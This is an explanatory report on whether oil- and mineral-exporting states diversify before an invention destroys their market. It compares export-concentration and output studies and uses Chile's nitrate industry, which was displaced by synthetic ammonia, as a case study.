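# Do resource-rich states diversify before a technological shock, and what explains failure?

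## What counts as diversifying, and what counts as a technological shock

Economic diversification, in a country that depends on oil, gas or minerals, is the growth of income sources that would survive the loss of the resource. Governments of such countries have heard for decades that they should diversify because resource prices swing widely, mines and wells employ few people, and deposits run out. A new product or process can also take away the market for a resource while plenty of it is still in the ground.

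Between 2022 and 2024, 94 of 143 developing economies earned more than 60% of their merchandise export revenue from commodities, according to *New dashboard helps countries chart a path beyond commodity dependence*, a notice from UNCTAD, the UN trade and development body. That count includes farm exporters, whose products are renewable. In *What Do We Know About Economic Diversification in Oil-Producing Countries?*, Ross (2017) found that scholars knew "surprisingly little" about how oil exporters diversify.

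Trade theory gives a reason not to diversify, since countries gain by specialising in what they make relatively cheaply and buying the rest. Cadot, Carrère and Strauss-Kahn begin with that objection in *Export Diversification*, a statistical study of 156 countries. They found that exports grow more varied as countries get richer, but only up to an income of about $25,000 per head, after which countries drop product lines and concentrate again. Ross sees no consensus on the value of diversifying, except for countries whose exports are extremely concentrated.

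### Rent, dependence and abundance

Resource rent is the revenue from selling a natural resource minus the cost of extracting it, where the cost includes a normal profit. In its accounts of national wealth, the World Bank (2024) subtracts operating costs and the "user cost" of machinery and buildings from revenue. The user cost is their wear plus the return that the same capital would normally earn. If a barrel of oil sells for $70, operating costs are $15 and the user cost is $10, the rent is $45. If the price drops to $45, revenue falls by about a third, but the rent falls by more than half, to $20. Since states usually collect much of the rent through royalties, taxes or ownership, a price drop can reduce public revenue from the resource by a larger percentage than it reduces sales revenue.

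Resource dependence is the share of a country's exports, revenue or output that comes from oil, gas or minerals. Resource abundance is resource rent per inhabitant. Two countries can be similar on one measure and very different on the other. *What drives successful economic diversification in resource-rich countries?* (Lashitew, Ross and Werker, 2020) compares Saudi Arabia, which sold oil, with Zambia, which sold copper. In the 1970s resources made up at least 95% of merchandise exports in both countries, but rent per head was nearly 130 times higher in Saudi Arabia. Canada and the Republic of Congo both had a rent of around $1,200 per head in 2014, but Canada's gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces) per head was nearly eight times larger, so rent was a much smaller share of its GDP.

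How resource-dependent a country appears varies with the measure used. In the late 1970s, resource rent came to nearly half of Saudi Arabia's GDP but only 12% of Zambia's, although resources made up almost the same share of both countries' exports. Lashitew and colleagues attribute the gap to a lack of competitive firms in poorer countries, where people farm, trade and build for the domestic market and export little of what they produce.

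The choice of measure also determines which countries a study includes. Lashitew and colleagues included the 42 countries where resources supplied at least a quarter of exports in the 1970s. Ross included the 40 countries with at least $300 of oil and gas income per head between 1995 and 2014. Ross deliberately did not select countries by present-day dependence, because a list of countries that still depend on oil leaves out those that have already diversified.

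### Diversifying exports, output, revenue, jobs and assets

"Diversification" can refer to exports, output, state revenue, jobs or assets, and a country can do well on one and badly on another. In *Global Economic Diversification Index 2026*, Prasad, Subramani and colleagues (2026) say the most popular measure, the non-commodity share of GDP, is misleading on its own. They argue that a country that adds only property development and local retail stays just as exposed to a commodity shock, because its customers spend oil money. They therefore score output, trade and government revenue separately and average the three.

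Nigeria shows why oil's share of GDP is a poor measure of diversification. Oil contributed only 4.16% of real GDP in the second quarter of 2026, as Financial Nigeria reported, but crude oil earned 47.79% of export income in the same quarter, according to the Peoples Gazette (2026). Even the export figure understates the country's dependence, because it leaves out other oil and gas products. A year earlier, those products earned about a third of export income, while crude earned 52.6% and non-oil products just 13.39%, according to official figures published by Zawya. Allianz Trade, a trade insurer, puts oil at above 60% of government revenue. If oil became worthless, Nigeria would keep nearly all its measured output but lose most of its foreign currency and most of its budget.

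The oil share of state revenue can also mislead. A new sales tax lowers that share at once, but if shoppers' wages come from an oil-funded state, the tax still collects oil money indirectly. A composite score does not remove such problems. In the index of Prasad and colleagues, the United States ranks first overall but 65th on revenue, mainly because it taxes lightly, which has little to do with dependence on any one source.

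Diversification is hardest to judge from jobs. Oil and mining need much capital and few workers, so almost everyone in an oil state works outside the oil sector, many in government offices that oil revenue pays for. It would be more useful to know how many jobs would last without that revenue, but the statistics seldom show this. Ross points out that a well-known dataset on employment and productivity by sector, which Margaret McMillan, Dani Rodrik and Íñigo Verduzco-Gallo analysed, covers 38 countries, only seven of them significant oil producers.

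Assets are what a country owns: machines and buildings, the skills of its people, land, reserves underground, and claims on the rest of the world. A government can diversify assets while exporting nothing but oil, by investing the rent in foreign shares and bonds through a state-owned investment fund, known as a sovereign wealth fund. Those investments would still bring in income if the country lost its oil revenue, but they would create hardly any jobs at home. The World Bank found ten countries in 2020 with more than 20% of their total wealth in nonrenewable resources. Its method values reserves as if annual rent will stay at its present level, so the estimates leave out the risk that an invention makes the reserves worthless.

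### The Theil index and the oil price

Researchers most often measure exports, because trade between countries leaves records at both ends. Their usual tool is the Theil index, a number that rises as fewer products dominate a country's exports:

T = (1/n) · Σ (xₖ/μ) · ln(xₖ/μ)

In the formula, n is the number of products in the trade classification, xₖ is what the country earns from exporting product k, and μ is its average export earnings per product, counting products it does not export. The ratio xₖ/μ compares earnings from product k with that average, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means summing over all products. Products with no exports add nothing to the sum. If every product earned the same, the index would be 0, because each ratio would be 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0. If a single product earned everything, the index would reach its maximum, ln(n).

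Between these ends, a country that exports m products in equal amounts scores ln(n/m). Cadot and colleagues used 4,991 products, so their maximum is about 8.5. Between 1988 and 2006 the scores in their data ranged from about 1.5 to 8.5, with an average of 4.9. A score of 1.5 is equivalent to exporting about 1,100 products equally, 4.9 to exporting fewer than 40, and 8.5 to exporting one. The average country exported about 2,060 products, but most of those products earned next to nothing.

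Scores from different datasets are not directly comparable, because the maximum score depends on how finely the classification divides products. The International Monetary Fund's *Export Diversification (ED)* dataset, which covers 200 countries from 1962 to 2014, is a Theil index despite its title, so a higher value means less diversification, whereas a higher value on the index of Prasad and colleagues means more.

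For oil exporters, the serious difficulty with measuring diversification by export shares is that a change in the oil price alone can move them. Suppose a country earns 60 from oil and 40 from other exports. If the oil price doubles and export volumes stay the same, oil earns 120 and its share of exports rises from 60% to 75%. If the other 40 is split equally among a hundred products, the Theil index of concentration, calculated on the classification of Cadot and colleagues, rises from 6.0 to 6.8. If the price halves instead, oil earns 30, its share falls to 43% and the index falls to 5.2. The government could then claim success at diversifying even though non-oil exports had not grown.

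Ross found that year-to-year changes in export concentration among oil producers follow the oil price closely. Sanctions and depleted wells also lower measured concentration, since they shrink oil exports without adding other exports. It is fairer to compare two years with similar oil prices, or to measure output in the rest of the economy directly.

Lashitew and colleagues looked at production, measuring growth in value added per head (output minus the cost of bought-in inputs) in manufacturing and services. This measure also has weaknesses. National accounts count refined petroleum and chemicals as manufacturing, and Ross notes that some governments record refined oil among their manufactured exports. Growth rates also exaggerate the progress of a country that starts from almost nothing. Oman's manufacturing grew by 10.9% a year per head between 1981 and 2014, the fastest of the 42 countries,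 but still made up only about 10% of GDP.

### What a technological shock is

A technological shock is a lasting fall in the value of what a country sells, caused by an invention. Three other kinds of loss can look the same in a finance ministry's accounts.

After a technological shock, a country can still extract and ship its oil or ore, but the old price does not come back. In a price cycle, the price falls and later recovers. Oil rose from around $25 a barrel in 2000 to more than $140 in 2008, then fell back to $50 and below. A government with savings or good credit can wait out such a slump, and closing profitable wells because of it would be a mistake. Depletion ends the supply while the product keeps its value. Governments can also see it coming, because a deposit's remaining life can be estimated, as the World Bank does, by dividing proven reserves by yearly extraction. War can shut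 a port or wreck a terminal, but buyers still want the product, often at a higher price, and sales can resume afterwards.

Such a shock can take several forms. An invention may provide a substitute, as when a laboratory or factory makes a material that used to be extracted from the ground. It may reduce the use of the product without copying it, as electric cars reduce the use of petrol. Or it may change the value of labour or other inputs. If machines do clerical work cheaply, a country that sells clerical work to foreign firms earns less from it. This third form can therefore hurt a country that has already moved from its resource into services.

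An invention that hurts one exporter can enrich another. Batteries and the switch to cleaner energy have raised demand for lithium, copper and cobalt, and Prasad and colleagues warn that this may deepen the dependence of the countries that mine them. Such a boom falls outside the definition of a shock, but it can lead to a shock later if battery makers learn to do without one of these metals.

It is easiest to tell a technological shock from an ordinary price cycle afterwards. New drilling methods opened American shale deposits and helped to push oil prices down after mid-2014. For a time no one could know whether exporters faced a lasting change or an ordinary slump, and prices later recovered. Governments have to act during that uncertainty, so it matters how much warning they get.

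### Lead time and the test of success

Lead time is the number of years between the first credible warning of a shock and the loss of income. Neither date is obvious, because the warning might be a laboratory result, the first commercial sale or the first year in which the rival product undercuts the old one, and income usually falls over several years. Dating the warning earlier makes a government look negligent rather than unlucky, so any verdict should state the dates used.

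A state has diversified successfully if other income replaced a substantial part of its resource income before the loss. In the earlier example, a country earns 60 from oil and 40 from other exports. If its other exports grow to 70 during the lead time and an invention then cuts oil earnings to 10, it earns 80 instead of the original 100, a painful but manageable loss. If its other exports had stayed at 40, it would earn 50.

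The test requires a country to replace a substantial part of its rent, not all of it, because few countries could replace it all. What counts as "substantial" is a judgement rather than a fixed percentage. Returns on foreign assets count as income, so a country can pass by investing its savings abroad. The reasons for its success don't count, since good policy and a lucky location can produce the same figures. Timing is part of the test because new industries, schools and ports cost money that the rent no longer provides after the loss. Rent per head determines how much a country has to replace. In the 1970s Saudi Arabia had far more income per person to replace than Zambia, but also far more money to do it with.

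### Four explanations for failure

The economic explanation is Dutch disease, in which resource income raises domestic wages, prices and the exchange rate until other tradable industries, those that export or compete with imports, shrink. The political explanation is that the rulers of a rentier state, which lives mainly from resource rents rather than taxes, may lose power if citizens and firms gain wealth of their own. A third explanation is failed government efforts to build up particular industries, known as industrial policy, as in states that spent their rents on steel mills and aluminium smelters that never covered their costs. A fourth view is that a state with few prospects in other industries does better to save its rent abroad and live on the returns than to diversify.

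## The record of oil and mineral exporters since 1962

All four explanations assume that resource exporters usually fail to diversify. Trade records since 1962 support that assumption for exports, especially in countries with a lot of oil per person. The evidence on domestic production is more mixed, and changes in the oil price account for some of the apparent successes and failures.

### Export concentration from 1962 to 2010

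The longest comparison comes from Ross, who used a Theil index that Papageorgiou and Spatafora built for the IMF from 45.3 million records of trade between pairs of countries. The index covers 38 of the 40 oil and gas producers, all but Brunei and Timor-Leste. If a country strikes oil halfway through the period, its exports will grow more concentrated whatever its government does. Ross therefore excluded eight countries that became significant producers only after 1990 (Equatorial Guinea, Suriname, Yemen and five former Soviet republics), which left 30 long-term producers.

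In 1962 the oil producers averaged 4.2 on the Theil index of export concentration, and the rest of the world averaged 4.05. By 2010 the average had fallen to 3.97 for the oil producers and 3.13 for the rest of the world. The fall of 0.92 outside the oil group is equivalent to exporting two and a half times as many products in equal amounts, while the oil producers' fall of 0.23 is equivalent to exporting about a quarter more.

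The size of the gap depends on the starting year. Most of the thirty countries did not yet produce much oil in the 1960s. From 1970 on, they did not diversify at all on average. From 1980 on, when high prices had already raised their concentration, they diversified about as fast as everyone else. Excluding the rich industrial countries from the comparison also narrows the gap but does not close it.

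Ross also followed the twenty countries with the most concentrated exports in 1970. Eleven of them were oil producers or later became so, and by 2010 all eleven had more concentrated exports than any of the other nine. Worldwide, fuel exporters were eight of the fifteen countries with the most concentrated exports in 1998 and all fifteen in 2010. Ross's method may exaggerate the contrast between oil and non-oil states, because it sorts countries by their oil income between 1995 and 2014. A country whose wells ran dry before then counts as a non-oil state, and its exports would look more varied simply because the oil had gone.

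Oil and gas income per head matters a great deal. Eighteen of the thirty earned more than $1,000 a head, and their export concentration was high and volatile, with almost no trend over the half-century. The other twelve, which earned between $300 and $1,000, had less concentrated exports than countries without oil and diversified only somewhat more slowly than those countries did.

Mineral exporters diversified much faster than oil exporters between 1962 and 1998, and from 1976 to 2000 their average matched that of the rest of the world. But only three long-term producers (Australia, Suriname and Zambia) earned enough from minerals to meet the same $300 threshold, so the result may not hold for mineral exporters in general.

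### The price boom after 1998

Between 1998 and 2010 the average oil price rose from about $18 to $86 a barrel in 2014 dollars. Of the 38 oil producers, 28 became more concentrated, two did not change and eight became less concentrated. The average oil producer's concentration index rose by 0.38, while the average for other countries fell by 0.05. Azerbaijan, where output also soared, had one of the largest increases, along with Venezuela, Trinidad and Tobago, and Russia.

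Few of the eight exceptions are models for other countries. Ross attributes the fall in Iran to sanctions and the falls in Bahrain, Syria and the United Arab Emirates to depleted reserves. Depletion is a doubtful explanation for the Emirates, which together with Saudi Arabia still supplied more than half of Western Asia's commodity exports in 2021–2023, according to UNCTAD's *The State of Commodity Dependence 2025* (2025). Even if the Emirates count as a success, at most five of the 38 countries diversified their exports during the boom for reasons other than sanctions or depletion.

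Rising concentration in a boom does not prove bad policy. Norway, Canada and Malaysia all let it rise while oil was expensive, and a government would have been foolish to leave profitable oil in the ground for the sake of an index. The longer trend is a better guide. Ross divided the thirty long-term producers by how they ranked among all countries in 2010:

- Ten were in the most concentrated tenth of the world: Algeria, Angola, the Republic of Congo, Gabon, Iraq, Kuwait, Libya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela.
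- Nine were in the more concentrated half but outside the top tenth: Colombia, Ecuador, Iran, Norway, Oman, Qatar, Syria, Trinidad and Tobago, and the United Arab Emirates.
- Eleven were in the less concentrated half: Argentina, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Malaysia, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Eight of those last eleven had been there since at least the early 1970s, so they had little diversifying left to do. Of the other 22, seven (about one in three) show a clear move towards more varied exports: Malaysia, Bahrain, New Zealand, Qatar, Iran, Oman and Colombia. Several more may have diversified a little, but their trends are hard to separate from changes in the oil price.

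Ross then looked for traits that distinguished the countries that diversified. Among oil producers, the change in concentration between 1998 and 2010 had no statistically significant link with population size or with how effective or accountable the government was. Countries that sold petrol cheaply at home tended to become more concentrated, but the link was weak. These are simple correlations across a few dozen countries, so they cannot rule out any of the four explanations, but they suggest that no single obvious trait explains the record.

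### Manufacturing and services from 1981 to 2014

A country can build factories for thirty years without lowering its export concentration if its oil income grows just as fast. Lashitew, Ross and colleagues therefore measured how fast the rest of the economy grew. They divided 42 resource-dependent countries into three groups by the share of oil, gas, coal and minerals in their exports during the 1970s. They then ranked the countries by the yearly growth of manufacturing output per head between 1981 and 2014. They chose manufacturing because public spending of resource money distorts it less than it distorts services.

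The table lists the four fastest-growing countries in each group. The last column shows how concentrated each country's exports were in 2010, according to Ross's data. "High" means the most concentrated tenth of countries, "moderate" the rest of the more concentrated half, and "low" the less concentrated half. Six of the twelve countries are not among Ross's 40 oil producers.

| Country | Resource share of exports, 1970s | Manufacturing growth per head, % a year | Services growth per head, % a year | Export concentration, 2010 |
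|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oman | over 85% | 10.9 | 4.7 | moderate |
| Laos | 51–85% | 9.3 | 11.8 | not covered |
| Indonesia | 51–85% | 8.6 | 8.0 | not covered |
| Egypt | 25–50% | 6.4 | 6.3 | not covered |
| Malaysia | 25–50% | 5.9 | 8.3 | low |
| Peru | 51–85% | 5.7 | 5.8 | not covered |
| Suriname | over 85% | 4.6 | 4.9 | moderate |
| Tunisia | 25–50% | 4.4 | 4.5 | not covered |
| Nigeria | over 85% | 4.3 | 6.1 | high |
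| Norway | 25–50% | 4.1 | 6.0 | moderate |
| Saudi Arabia | over 85% | 3.9 | 2.6 | high |
| Chile | 51–85% | 3.0 | 5.3 | not covered |

Angola and Syria came last, with manufacturing output per head shrinking by more than 6% a year. Across all 42 resource-dependent countries it grew by an average of 2.6% a year, against 3.7% in countries without much resource wealth. Countries vary so much that this gap is not statistically significant. Manufactured exports per head grew faster in the resource-dependent group, at 6.8% a year against 3.8%, though this difference was not significant either.

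The shortfall is clearer in services. Service output per head grew by 3.7% a year in the resource-dependent countries and 5.1% elsewhere, and service exports grew by 4.5% against 6.5%. Both differences are statistically significant. If two countries started level and grew at these rates for 33 years, the faster one would end with service output per head more than 50% higher.

The finding fits poorly with a simple version of Dutch disease, in which oil income hurts manufacturing and helps local services. Lashitew and colleagues suggest that modern services need more skills, innovation and bank credit than resource-dependent countries usually have, and that price slumps may wipe out gains in services more easily than gains in manufacturing. They also consider whether refining and petrochemicals inflate the manufacturing figures, but think this less likely because manufactured exports, which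 come from a different data source, show no link with resource dependence either.

Among the 42 countries, resource wealth in the 1970s did not predict slower growth in manufacturing or services afterwards, whether wealth was measured by exports, share of GDP or rent per head. The comparison covers only countries that were already dependent on resources. It also sets a low bar, because a government with far more money to invest than its neighbours might have been expected to do better than average.

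### Oman's fast growth from a tiny base

Oman led the ranking because its manufacturing started from almost nothing. Manufacturing output per head grew about thirtyfold in 33 years, while GDP per head grew by 1.7% a year and less than doubled. Manufacturing ended at only a tenth of GDP, so it must have begun at around 1% or less. In current prices, its output rose about eightyfold, from $69.5 million in 1981 to $5.6 billion in 2014. Its final share of GDP is about the level common in sub-Saharan Africa.

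Much of Oman's new manufacturing also depended on oil and gas. Lashitew and colleagues note that resource-based goods continued to dominate its manufactured exports, and that gas processing plants opened in 2000. Natural resources made up at least 95% of total exports in the 1970s, and that share hardly changed afterwards. When the oil price fell after 2014, the government ran deficits of 16.5% of GDP in 2015 and 20.3% in 2016.

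Yet Oman is also one of the seven long-term producers whose exports became clearly more varied on Ross's measure. This is probably because the index treats crude oil and natural gas as different products. An oil exporter that starts selling gas becomes less concentrated on the index, although an invention that replaced fossil fuels would reduce the value of both exports. The same may be true of Qatar, another large gas exporter. For a country facing a technological shock, the number of products that would keep their value matters more than the total number it sells.

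### Why the two studies give different impressions

Oil and mineral exporters appear to have failed to diversify their exports, although their output appears to have grown normally except in services, where growth was weak. Low starting points and the rising oil price explain part of the difference. Manufactured exports per head grew by 14.6% a year in Nigeria and 10.1% in Saudi Arabia, according to Lashitew and colleagues. Both countries were still among the most concentrated tenth of exporters in 2010.

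The results also depend on the starting year. Lashitew and colleagues start in 1981, close to a peak in the oil price. In Ross's data too, oil producers keep pace with the rest of the world from 1980 onward. The gap over the whole half-century comes largely from the 1970s, when price shocks raised concentration among oil producers while other countries diversified.

The two studies also cover different countries. Lashitew and colleagues include exporters of copper, tin and mixed minerals, and several of their best performers, including Laos, Peru and Chile, earned too little from oil to be on Ross's list. Output data also include firms that sell only at home, such as cement works and mobile phone companies, which export indexes omit.

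Malaysia is the clearest success on both measures. Its manufacturing and services output per head each grew by more than 5% a year, and its exports went from more concentrated than the world median in the 1970s to less concentrated by 2010. Norway's manufacturing and services grew steadily, but its exports stayed moderately concentrated. Oman nominally meets the criteria, with the reservations above.

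Indonesia is outside Ross's sample, but other figures suggest that it belongs beside Malaysia. Manufactures rose from 7% of its goods exports in 1983 to 50% in 1992. Cheaper oil can explain only a small part of that rise. If the value of all other exports had fallen by two-thirds while manufactured exports stood still, the manufactured share would have reached only about 18%. Manufacturing's share of GDP peaked at 27% before the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and has declined since. But the government began its broad reforms only in the 1980s, in response to the collapse of oil prices, so most of the new exports arrived after the loss of income. Indonesia recovered because it could still sell oil at a lower price and had a large workforce for light industry. A country whose product became almost worthless would have had less income during the change.

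### African oil exporters and their neighbours

Neighbouring African countries share many handicaps, such as high transport costs and weak infrastructure, so comparing those with and without oil helps show whether oil hinders diversification. Ross found that export concentration fell among sub-Saharan countries without oil and rose among those with it. In 2010 every African oil producer in the data, including those in North Africa, was in the most concentrated tenth of the world. Nigeria, Angola and the Republic of Congo were more concentrated than their oil income per head would predict, so the amount of oil does not fully explain the pattern. Africa's mineral producers fared better, and Zambia, South Africa and Mauritania all diversified over the long run.

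Ross and Werker (2024), in *Diversification in resource-rich Africa, 1999–2019*, extended the comparison past the price fall of 2014. They chose the twelve sub-Saharan countries where rent from oil, gas and minerals averaged at least 5% of GDP over the two decades, and added Botswana, whose diamonds the World Bank's rent figures leave out. They compared the median country in this group with the median resource-poor country in the region, using figures per head and adjusted for inflation.

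| Change per head, 1999–2019 | Resource-rich median | Resource-poor median |
|---|---|---|
| Manufactured exports | +3% | +55% |
| Service exports | +18% | +81% |
| Food and farm exports | +42% | +18% |
| Manufacturing output | +35% | +17% |
| Services output | +34% | +56% |
| Wealth other than oil, gas and minerals | +16% | +31% |

As in the larger study of 42 countries, manufacturing for the home market held up while services lagged. Exports of manufactures barely grew, even though these years included the largest commodity boom in a century. In 2019 the typical resource-rich country exported only $52 of manufactures per person, and the typical resource-poor country only $23, so a few new factories can produce a large percentage increase. Nigeria's manufactured exports per person rose almost nineteenfold but reached only $36.

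Some of the underlying numbers are also doubtful. Gabon's manufacturing output per head reportedly rose tenfold, but Ross and Werker suspect this may reflect a change of definition. Botswana appears to export $2,222 of manufactures per head, far more than any other country in the group. Natural resources make up only 8.5% of its exports in the same trade data, a share Ross and Werker call implausibly low, so much of what is counted as manufactures is probably diamonds.

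Botswana, Nigeria and Zambia did best, each beating the typical resource-poor country in manufacturing output, services output and wealth outside the resource sector, but all three remained dependent on resources. Copper still made up about 72% of Zambia's exports in 2019. Between 2003 and 2018 Zambia began exporting only six new types of product, which together were worth $113 million, or about 1% of exports. The largest was flavoured water. Zambia also had the group's largest fall on the economic complexity index, which is higher for countries that export many products few others can make. Ross had earlier counted Zambia among Africa's long-run diversifiers, but a copper boom quickly reversed that progress.

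### Whether the pattern has held since 2014

No later study repeats Ross's half-century comparison, but UNCTAD has more recent counts of commodity-dependent countries, including farm exporters. It found 106 in 2012–2014 and 103 in 2021–2023, and 99 countries were on both lists.

The seven that left were Comoros, Guatemala, Indonesia, Iran, Myanmar, Palau, and Trinidad and Tobago, according to a summary of the report on the website Invest Time. Antigua and Barbuda, Panama, South Africa and Ukraine joined. Indonesia's departure fits its long record in manufacturing. Sanctions cut Iran's oil sales for much of the period. Trinidad and Tobago had one of the sharpest rises in concentration during the earlier boom, so its exit may partly be a reversal of that rise, as the average oil price was about 20% lower in 2021–2023 than in 2012–2014.

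The number of commodity-dependent countries has not fallen since 2000–2002, despite two decades of advice to diversify. UNCTAD's *World commodity trends and prospects* (2025) lists 92 in 2000–2002, 97 in 2010–2012 and 103 in 2021–2023. The last figure is probably not comparable with the others, because it includes eight developed countries, such as Norway and Australia. Its breakdown into farm, energy and mining exporters adds up to 95, the number of developing countries. If the earlier totals also cover only developing countries, the comparable figure for 2021–2023 is 95, and UNCTAD's latest count, for 2022–2024, is 94.

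The mix of commodity-dependent developing countries has changed more than their total number. The number that depend mainly on energy exports rose from 36 to 39 and then fell to 33, while the number that depend mainly on mining rose from 13 to 21 and then 24. UNCTAD attributes the shift mostly to prices. Every country in Central and West Africa remained commodity-dependent. Africa's commodity exports were worth 5.6% less in 2021–2023 than a decade earlier, because oil was cheaper and Algeria, Angola and Nigeria sold much less of it.

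UNCTAD also cites an estimate that the average commodity-dependent developing country would need nearly 190 years to halve the gap between its export concentration and that of a non-dependent country. The figure is best read as a measure of how slow the change has been, not as a forecast. A country with a lead time of ten or twenty years before a technological shock would have to diversify many times faster than the average.

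In *Determinants of Export Diversification in Resource-Dependent Economies*, Calzada Olvera and Spinola (2024) tried to avoid the problem of concentration indices by following more than 5,000 products from 1995 to 2019. They looked for a common sign of comparative advantage, that a product makes up at least as large a share of a country's exports as of world exports, and tested what predicted it four years later. A one-standard-deviation rise in their price index for a country's minerals and fuels was associated with a 12-percentage-point lower chance of an advantage in a given product outside mining and energy. That is a very large effect, since countries had an advantage in only about 19% of such cases to begin with.

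Price changes may still account for part of it, since higher mineral prices reduce every other product's share of exports. A textile exporter could then lose its measured advantage in textiles while shipping as much cloth as before.

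## Exporters whose product was replaced by an invention

Few countries in the trade records since 1962 lost their main export to an invention. Earlier history has clearer cases, which help test the widely held view that economies restructure after a loss rather than before it. While a mine or plantation pays well, investors earn more by expanding it than by starting a textile mill, and imported cloth is cheap. After the loss, capital and workers need another use, the currency buys fewer imports, and no rich industry remains to resist change. Indonesia fits this view because it made broad reforms after oil prices collapsed in the 1980s.

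An opposing view is that a country can build only on the firms, skills and trading links it already has when the loss comes. New factories after a collapse are consistent with either view. A place that had little besides the lost product is a better test, because new industries should appear there too if a loss is enough to cause change.

### Chilean nitrate at its peak

Sodium nitrate is a salt that farmers used as fertiliser and manufacturers used to make explosives. The main deposits lay in the Atacama Desert, in provinces that Chile took from Peru and Bolivia in the War of the Pacific (1879–1883). The Chilean government left the nitrate works in private hands and taxed each tonne exported. At the peak, nitrate supplied more than three-quarters of Chile's exports and over half of its state revenue (Rodríguez-Morales 2026, *From Boom to Bust*). *The Politics of Direct Taxation in Chile,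 1870s–1890s* describes how part of the economic elite used the boom to stop paying direct taxes, which left the state dependent on export duties.

Nitrate mattered much less for jobs. The works employed about 44,500 people in 1919, or 3.3% of the national workforce, according to *El fin del ciclo de expansión del salitre en Chile* (González Miranda, Calderón Gajardo and Artaza Barrios, 2016). The paper also cites estimates that nitrate averaged about 18% of output in 1880–1930 and about 30% in 1900–1920. A collapse would therefore take away a great deal of rent and foreign currency but leave most Chileans in their existing jobs.

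### Warnings from 1910

In 1913 the German chemical company BASF opened a factory that made ammonia from hydrogen and the nitrogen in air, using a process that Fritz Haber had discovered and Carl Bosch had scaled up. Another German process turned ammonia into nitric acid, the main ingredient of most explosives. Together the two processes could replace Chilean nitrate in both of its markets, fertilizer and explosives.

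Alejandro Bertrand, a Chilean expert on the fertiliser trade, published warnings about the nitrate industry's future in 1910, 1912 and 1915. Officials and producers thought he exaggerated. An anonymous book of 1918 mocked his "sinister" forecasts and said there was no basis for expecting Germany to tax Chilean nitrate to protect its new synthetic nitrogen factories. It argued that if those factories were as cheap to run as Bertrand said, they would not need protection. Bertrand was wrong about the tax, but only because synthetic nitrogen could compete without it. Also in 1918, a workers' newspaper in the nitrate port of Iquique complained that the government had never bothered to examine the industry's future.

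The First World War hid the threat to Chile's nitrate exports. Germany bought 33% of Chile's nitrate in 1913 but none in 1915, because of the Allied blockade. Demand for explosives in Britain and the United States more than made up for the loss, and exports peaked at almost three million tonnes in 1916, according to Bastias Saavedra's *Nitrate Production in Latin America*. When the war ended, exports fell by 69% in one year. The number of works shipping nitrate dropped from 111 in November 1918 to 20 in May 1919. In about five weeks at the start of 1919, the authorities shipped nearly 8,400 unemployed workers out of the region.

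Exports then recovered to about 2.4 million tonnes in 1924–25, nearly the pre-war level, but the world market had grown far larger. Chile's share of the world's nitrogen fertiliser fell from 54.7% in 1913 to 23.9% in 1922. The 1922 figure overstates the decline at the time because that was a slump year, but by 1929–30 the share was only about 16%, based on production figures in *La COSACH y la crisis de la industria salitrera* (González Miranda and Lizama Gavilán, 2021). An official who watched only tonnage would have mistaken the industry's long-term decline for a cyclical slump.

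Chile had 21 years of lead time, counting from Bertrand's first warning to the final collapse in 1931, or 18 years counting from the first ammonia factory. González Miranda and colleagues argue that the boom ended in 1919 and that historians have wrongly tied its end to the Great Depression. Their date shortens the lead time to between six and nine years. Rodríguez-Morales describes the German launch of synthetic nitrate in 1928 as unexpected. That is hard to accept after eighteen years of published warnings, although few people may have expected the product to be so cheap.

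### What Chile did with the time

Producers usually responded to low prices by forming a cartel. They formed five between 1884 and 1909, each including nearly every firm, and Chilean law allowed them to do so openly. Carrera Galleguillos (2020), in *Quasi-experiments in Competition and Public Policy*, used monthly plant records to study the cartels' effects on the industry. About nine new plants opened each year during cartel periods, compared with five in competitive periods. The newcomers were less productive, by about a third of the industry average. Existing members would have earned roughly 40% more if they could have kept the newcomers out. The cartels thus left Chile with more plants, many of them weak, shortly before a cheaper rival arrived.

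The next attempt to restrict output failed almost at once. In August 1913 producers who accounted for about two-thirds of output agreed to cut production by 10% for six months. The other firms produced more, new works opened, and the year's total exceeded the previous level. After the slump of 1919 a new producers' association fixed a minimum price, and the market price reached a record $86.50 a tonne in 1920, but from 1922 it never rose above $50 again. High prices also gave foreign buyers a reason to find another source. The economist Jorge Ahumada later blamed the clumsy policy of the nitrate monopolies, along with the war, for driving Germany to make its own nitrate.

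The nitrate industry was late to adopt cheaper production methods. The average nitrate content of its ore fell from 26% in 1903 to 14.9% in 1930, and the standard refining method, the Shanks process, wasted much of the poorer ore. Producers had invested their capital in Shanks plants and resisted changing them. The industry founded a scientific institute only in 1918. In 1926 the Guggenheims, an American mining family, began production with a new process that could treat low-grade ore with far fewer workers. Sater's *Nitrate Industry* concludes that the new process slowed the decline but did not stop it.

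The export duty made the problem worse. It was a fixed sum per tonne, set when the ore contained about 50% nitrate, and the state kept it unchanged as ore quality fell and costs rose. In *Nitrate Export Collapse and the Great Depression*, Lüders and Wagner (2003) attribute this to governments' incentives, since a tax cut would have reduced revenue immediately but largely benefited later governments by prolonging the industry's life. They also grant that it would have been hard to predict how long Chile's market power would last.

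The Chilean state became less dependent on the nitrate duty. González Miranda and Lizama Gavilán put nitrate's share of government revenue at 67.9% in 1894, 49.7% in 1920 and 23.7% in 1929. Part of this was real diversification, since Chile introduced an income tax in 1924. But the government did not save during the good years of the late 1920s. Riveros (2009) found in *La Gran Depresión (1929-1932) en Chile* that it increased public works spending by 128% between 1928 and 1929 and paid for much of the programme with foreign loans.

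Chile's last response was to merge most of the industry into the Compañía de Salitres de Chile (COSACH) under a law of July 1930. The state took half of the shares and gave up the export duty so that COSACH could undercut synthetic nitrogen. In exchange, the state was to receive $80 million over four years, according to Sater's *Chilean Nitrate Company (COSACH)*, and take half of any profit or loss after that. The duty had brought in $30 million in a single year, according to Time's *Business & Finance*. COSACH began with debts of 1,564 million pesos, more than half of its nominal capital, and could not sell all of its first season's output. Talks with the German producers had led to an agreement on equal prices, which favoured the synthetic nitrogen factories because their production and transport costs were lower. The government abolished COSACH in 1933 and replaced it a year later with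 a state-controlled sales monopoly.

Of these measures, only the income tax added a source of income outside nitrate. Cartels, better refining and the merger were attempts to save the nitrate industry. The railways, ports and schools that the state had built with nitrate money probably helped later industry more, although it built them for other reasons.

### The collapse

Nitrate exports fell by 91.6% between 1929 and 1932, and the duty the state collected fell by 84.5%. Rodríguez-Morales, citing the historian Rory Miller, reports that prices fell by more than 90% and over 200 nitrate works closed. The 90% figure is so close to the fall in exports that it may describe exports rather than prices. The 200 closures must have been spread over several decades, because Riveros found only 137 works operating in 1914 and 53 in 1922.

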